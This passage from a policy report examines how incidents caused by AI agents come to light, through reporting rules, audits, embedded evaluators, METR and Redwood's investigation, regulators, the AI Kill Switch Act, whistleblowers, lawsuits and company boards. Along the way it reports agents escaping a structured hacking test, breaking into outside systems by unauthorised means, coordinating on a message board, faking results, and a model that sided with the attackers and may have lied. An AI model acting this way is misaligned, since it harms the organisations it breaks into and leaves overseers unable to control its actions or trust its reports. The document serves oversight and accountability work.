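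A similar rule for AI would waive or reduce the regulator's fine for an incident if the developer reported it within, say, 72 hours. A developer that did not report the incident would face the full fine plus a daily charge. The charge would have to rise with the company's size, since $1 million a day means little to OpenAI but could destroy a start-up.

Protection should not cover false reports. Otherwise, a developer could send a vague notice on time and leave out important facts, as Cruise did when it omitted the dragging from its first report. But early accounts are often wrong for innocent reasons, so the rule would need to distinguish honest errors from knowing omissions. California and New York already make a comparable distinction for developers' public statements about catastrophic risk, which are not punishable if they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

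The analogy with aviation is limited because controllers, crew and flight recorders usually provide other evidence of a pilot's mistake, while an AI developer may hold the only complete record of what its agent did. Leniency for reporting is less attractive to a company that expects never to be caught, so the law has to rely more on penalties for failing to report.

Confidentiality may persuade companies to share embarrassing details with a regulator, but it also leaves customers and victims without information they could act on. A law could keep technical details confidential while requiring the developer to tell each affected organisation what the agent had reached and how to fix the vulnerability.

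If a prompt report cancelled every consequence, a company could keep running careless tests as long as it reported each break-in within three days. The waiver should therefore cover only the regulator's fine, leaving victims free to claim for their losses, and it should shrink or disappear for a developer that keeps reporting the same failure.

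## Audits, investigations, whistleblowers, liability and company structure

A company that misses an incident or decides to keep quiet about it will not file a report, and officials who rely on reports may never learn that one is missing. Auditors, investigators, employees, courts and directors can look inside the company for incidents it has not reported. How useful they are depends on how they get information, who can get them to act, what they can impose, and whether anyone has used them.

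### Audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law, SB 315, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire a third party each year to check whether they comply with it. Audits begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must publish a redacted version of each report and send copies to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency (Hoodline, 2026). They must also keep the full text for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

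Annual audits find incidents slowly. An auditor who visited OpenAI a few months after the Hugging Face attack might have found the record of 27 June, when staff let a hacking test continue after an alert, but probably not a break-in that OpenAI had missed among billions of agent runs. Audits are better suited to checking whether a developer has a working system for detecting and reporting incidents. An auditor can't fine anyone, so the consequences depend on whether the attorney general reads the report and acts on it.

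The developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and can keep the work for another five years by overlooking a problem. If there is a 10% chance that the problem comes out and costs the auditor $30 million in other business, leniency is worth $5 million and has an expected cost of $3 million. If a regulator assigned the auditors and the developer could not dismiss them, the auditor would no longer gain the $5 million by being lenient.

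Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for auditors' conflicts of interest in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally picked and paid the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit, and their plants later polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. It would also be harder to repeat with AI, because there is no agreed measure of a developer's safety that a second inspector could check, as there is for a chimney's emissions.

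An opinion article in Fortune (2026) points out that public companies do not decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But they do pay their auditors, and this has gone badly wrong. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit, and approved accounts that turned out to be false. In response, Congress barred accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit and created a body to inspect auditors.

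### Evaluators inside the companies

The White House accord of September 2026 has none of these protections. The six companies that signed it agreed to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke the promise would face embarrassment at most.

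Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit embedded evaluators and give them much the same access as staff. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that examining a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. That seems right, since the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

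Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work under such terms. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

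OpenAI's programme followed a month later. OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares the main arrangements at the two companies.

| Developer | Evaluator | Subject and time | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and company practices; six staff | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
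| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers; six staff for four months | Unrestricted conversations only with pre-approved employees |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | First phase covers that run only |
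| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Covers tests made after the main training |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but the November terms fall short of it. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

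The restriction on conversations matters most for the question of concealment. If an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had kept a break-in secret for a month, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it by other means, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo could still tell readers that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and how the refusal limited its conclusions, but readers would not know what OpenAI had refused to confirm. Apollo can also publicly describe the limits of its work, a right that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls essential.

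Companies have legitimate reasons for some of these limits. Evaluators who can see a developer's secrets become targets for theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a good reason to keep model architecture off limits, but a poor reason to restrict which employees an evaluator may question.

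Some evaluators also have business reasons to please the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly, although the two already ran a joint business group. Several evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have significant other business. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should not depend on it financially. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but the team that manages the partnership may feel more pressure to keep it. Goodfire is also an odd choice, because Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

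METR avoids payment altogether, which removes the most obvious conflict. It still needs developers to invite it back.

### What METR and Redwood could check

In August 2026, METR investigated the Hugging Face attack with Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that its staff worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outside investigators. This worry affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it suppressed anything important, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would not have had to consider future invitations.

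Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, a copy of the message board the agents had used, and interviews with nine researchers. OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information. METR said the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

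OpenAI confined the investigation to seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded several other subjects:

- how well the safeguards worked
- how far the agents got into OpenAI's own systems
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI had investigated and what it planned to fix

The list covers most of what an outsider would want to know about the company's conduct. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood's summary of the work, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and were not asked to confirm its claims. The investigators' report is therefore not a check on OpenAI's account of its own decisions in June and July.

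The evidence was also difficult to analyse. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had since deactivated, so the investigators could not question or rerun it. There was too much text to read, so they used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to sort through it. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on that same model. It tended to adopt the attackers' point of view, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

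The investigation improved because OpenAI kept extending it. The original plan was to spend two days on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators said this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search. The investigators then estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. OpenAI deserves some credit, since it could have ended the investigation after two days.

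According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. It has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. A proposal reported by Common Dreams would go further and create an official investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which can subpoena witnesses after a plane crash and require the airline to preserve the wreckage.

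### Official inquiries

Some authorities can already demand evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can order a company to hand over documents and answer questions, and a court can enforce the order. Its penalties are weak because a first case of unfair or deceptive conduct usually leads only to an order telling the company what to do, with fines if the company breaks it. Still, Joseph Sullivan's conviction over his conduct at Uber shows that concealing information during a pending FTC investigation can be a crime.

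A congressional committee can issue subpoenas too, but it cannot fine a developer for an incident. Companies do not have to answer a letter from a single member, as Greg Casar found with Anthropic. Hearings can still produce evidence under oath and put pressure on other members to legislate.

The European Commission has the strongest existing powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents, appoint experts to evaluate a model, and require access to the model through its interface or source code. It can tell a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and it can fine a company for breaking the rules or for giving misleading answers. So far, it is known to have used only its power to demand documents, in the information requests of August 2026. It can act without an incident report from the company, but it needs a reason to think that the Act applies, and lawyers disagree about whether the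 Act covers break-ins during tests.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give the US government an emergency power over AI models. The bill would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems trained with more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down.

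If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, the secretary could order the company to do any of these things, in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would verify this, by inspection if necessary. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and the secretary would have five days to answer, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A federal appeals court could review it later.

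The Hugging Face attack might not have counted under the bill, which excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents were taking a structured hacking test. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define other structured testing, so OpenAI would have a serious argument that the exclusion applies. The Medicare break-in is more likely to count because it was not a security test. But the bill defines loss of control mainly as pursuing a goal the developer did not intend, and the agent was pursuing its assigned research, though by unauthorised means.

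Rep. Ted Lieu's office says that no law guarantees companies can shut down a malfunctioning system. That is a real gap, but it was not the problem in June, when OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test after the alert and advised against doing so. An outside order would have helped only if the government had known what was happening. The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, and the attack on Hugging Face began 14 days after the staff gave that advice.

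A company that disobeyed a shutdown order could owe up to $20 million a day. OpenAI's revenue was about $110 million a day last summer, so a company that cared only about money might gain by keeping a popular model running and paying the fine, at least until the government obtained a court order. The fine would be more effective for an internal research model, which earns nothing directly. Timothy Laseter's worry about punishment also applies more strongly to this bill than to fines for late reporting, because the incident itself would lead to the shutdown, and reporting it promptly might bring the order sooner.

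Rep. Ted Lieu called on Congress to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill by the end of 2026 (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The bill has not become law.

### Whistleblowers

Employees often know about an incident long before investigators do. More than 100 people at Cruise knew that one of its cars had dragged a woman before the company began briefing officials. Any of them could have corrected the official account with a phone call, but they might have lost their job for it.

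California's SB 53 protects AI employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It bars retaliation against them for reporting to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

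SB 53's whistleblower protection might not have covered an engineer who wanted to report that Services Australia had been waiting 29 days for a warning, because most of the 2026 incidents did not meet the law's definitions. An older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of any law, but the engineer would have needed to identify such a breach. Illinois will add whistleblower protections in 2027, as Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

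The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and job applicants as well as employees, and they can report to an authority without first telling the company. They may also go public if the authority fails to act or if the danger is imminent. If the company punishes someone who has reported a breach, it must prove that it had another reason. The directive may be of limited help to an engineer in San Francisco, because it takes effect through national laws in Europe.

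The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of these gaps in the United States. It would protect reports of AI security flaws and of serious dangers that a company had failed to address, even if no law specifically banned them. Employees who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and double their lost pay, and companies could not make employees sign these rights away.

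In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with such evaluators, which it did the following month. The contracts don't settle why the employees were fired, because a company can want outside assessments and still punish staff who talk to the assessors without permission. But the dismissals don't prove retaliation, since developers have real secrets to protect and nobody independent has reported what the three disclosed.

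Whichever side is right in the dispute, the law has a gap, because SB 53 does not include private evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report. Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. If that is accurate, OpenAI's embedded assessors will learn less from talking to employees, whatever their contracts allow.

OpenAI had faced a similar accusation before. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had criticised its security after the 2023 intrusion. He linked his dismissal to a security memo he had sent to the board. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns and accused him of leaking information. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman apologised and the company dropped the threat.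 Such agreements can silence people without anyone being fired, especially when the shares are worth millions.

### Lawsuits

A lawsuit lets an injured party obtain a company's internal documents without waiting for a regulator. Most claims over a rogue agent would probably rest on negligence. The claimant would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage that the law compensates.

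Hugging Face would have a reasonably strong case on the second point. A court judges reasonable care partly by what the defendant could foresee, and after the warning signs of May and June, OpenAI had good reason to foresee another escape. Hugging Face would still have to show that stopping the tests would have prevented the attack, and it would have to quantify its losses. US courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses in negligence cases, so it might not recover some of them.

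Services Australia would have more trouble recovering damages. The break-in took up some staff time and led to a repair that the portal needed anyway. To recover anything for the 29-day delay, the agency would have to show that the delay itself did damage, for example because someone else used the weakness in the meantime. Negligence law compensates people for harm, so a company that exposes a stranger to danger without harming them usually owes nothing. A jury can add much more in punitive damages if it finds the conduct bad enough, as in the Tesla verdict, but only when the claim for harm succeeds.

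Shareholders face different obstacles. Under the main US antifraud rule, they must prove that the defendant made a materially false or misleading statement, intended to deceive or was at least reckless, and that they relied on the statement and lost money when the truth came out. That loss is hard to prove at a company as large as Anthropic, because ordinary price movements can hide a loss of billions. Investors who bought shares in its IPO would not have to prove intent, but their damages depend on the shares falling below the offering price, and the shares rose on the first day. Investors in a private company such as OpenAI can also sue for fraud, although large investors may prefer to negotiate quietly for a better price.

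States can sue more easily because they can enforce the law without having suffered a loss themselves. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and accused the company of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has tested these allegations.

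The suit may be more valuable for its evidence than for any penalty. If it survives early challenges, the state can question executives under oath and demand internal messages, possibly including some about the timing of the Medicare notice. Companies often settle before such material becomes public, so the terms of any settlement would also matter.

### Who controls the company

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their structure lets them put safety before profit. Both are public benefit corporations, which Delaware law requires to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people their conduct affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, not the people affected. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $25 billion at OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion.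 In a listed company such as Anthropic, shares worth $2 million are enough.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints OpenAI's directors and can remove them. It held about 26% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. In agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI accepted that its directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. A committee of the foundation can also stop the release of a model. These formal powers are strong, but most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and they depend largely on management to tell them when something has gone wrong.

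Anthropic gives a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company. Under the original design, the trustees elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They have appointed directors but have not publicly fought with investors. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. In February 2026, the trust did not prevent Anthropic from weakening its pledge to pause, although the trustees may have agreed with the change.

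At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so other shareholders cannot outvote him. He could order an expensive pause without fearing for his job, or ignore a board that wanted one. Whether Meta pauses therefore depends on his judgment, though the company must still meet its duties to disclose information to investors.

### Testing a board: November 2023

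OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then controlled the company outright, tried once to use its independence. On 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors had no vote, and the board did not consult Microsoft, which had committed billions of dollars.

Altman's dismissal lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to him and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them were loyal to Altman or thought the board had acted badly. If the company collapsed, employees could also have lost a planned sale of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

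This shows that a board can legally act against investors' interests and still lose. Investors did not need votes, because the staff could leave for jobs elsewhere and the company was worth little without them. An order to stop training for a year could provoke the same reaction today, since employees' shares are worth far more than they were in 2023.

The board's dismissal of Altman is an imperfect test, however, because it did not follow an AI incident and the directors explained so little that employees had no reason to take their side. A law firm that reviewed the affair for the new board concluded that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about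 the company's safety processes. If she is right, the board's first problem was that, like regulators, it relied on the chief executive to tell it what was happening.

A board with a clear record of a dangerous incident might do better, particularly if staff shared its concern. OpenAI's employees have since shown they will challenge its leaders too, as they did over Greg Brockman's political donations. No board at a frontier developer is known to have overruled its chief executive to stop work after an AI incident.

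### The mechanisms side by side

| Mechanism | How it gets information | Who can start it | What it can impose | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits | Annual access to the developer's records | The law, with an auditor the developer hires | Nothing directly; the state can seek penalties | None until 2028 |
| Embedded evaluators, including under the White House accord | Access agreed with the developer | The developer | Publicity | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |
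| METR and Redwood's investigation | Transcripts and interviews that OpenAI provided | OpenAI | Publicity | One report on the Hugging Face attack |
| Federal Trade Commission | Compulsory demands for documents and answers | The commission | Binding orders, then fines for breaking them | Inquiry open |
| Congress | Testimony, and subpoenas by committees | Committees; single members can only ask | Publicity and new laws | Hearings and letters |
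| European Commission | Compulsory requests, expert evaluations and access to models | The Commission | Fines, and restriction or withdrawal of a model | Information requests |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Company reports, subpoenas and inspections | Secretary of Homeland Security | Shutdown, and up to $20 million a day for disobeying | Not law |
| Whistleblower laws | Employees' own knowledge | Employees | Compensation or reinstatement after retaliation | Disputed dismissals at OpenAI |
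| Lawsuits | Documents and sworn testimony | Injured parties, shareholders or states | Damages, penalties and court orders | California's suit against OpenAI |
| Boards and trusts | Mostly management | Directors or trustees | Dismissal of executives, or a halt to a release | Altman's dismissal in 2023, reversed in five days |
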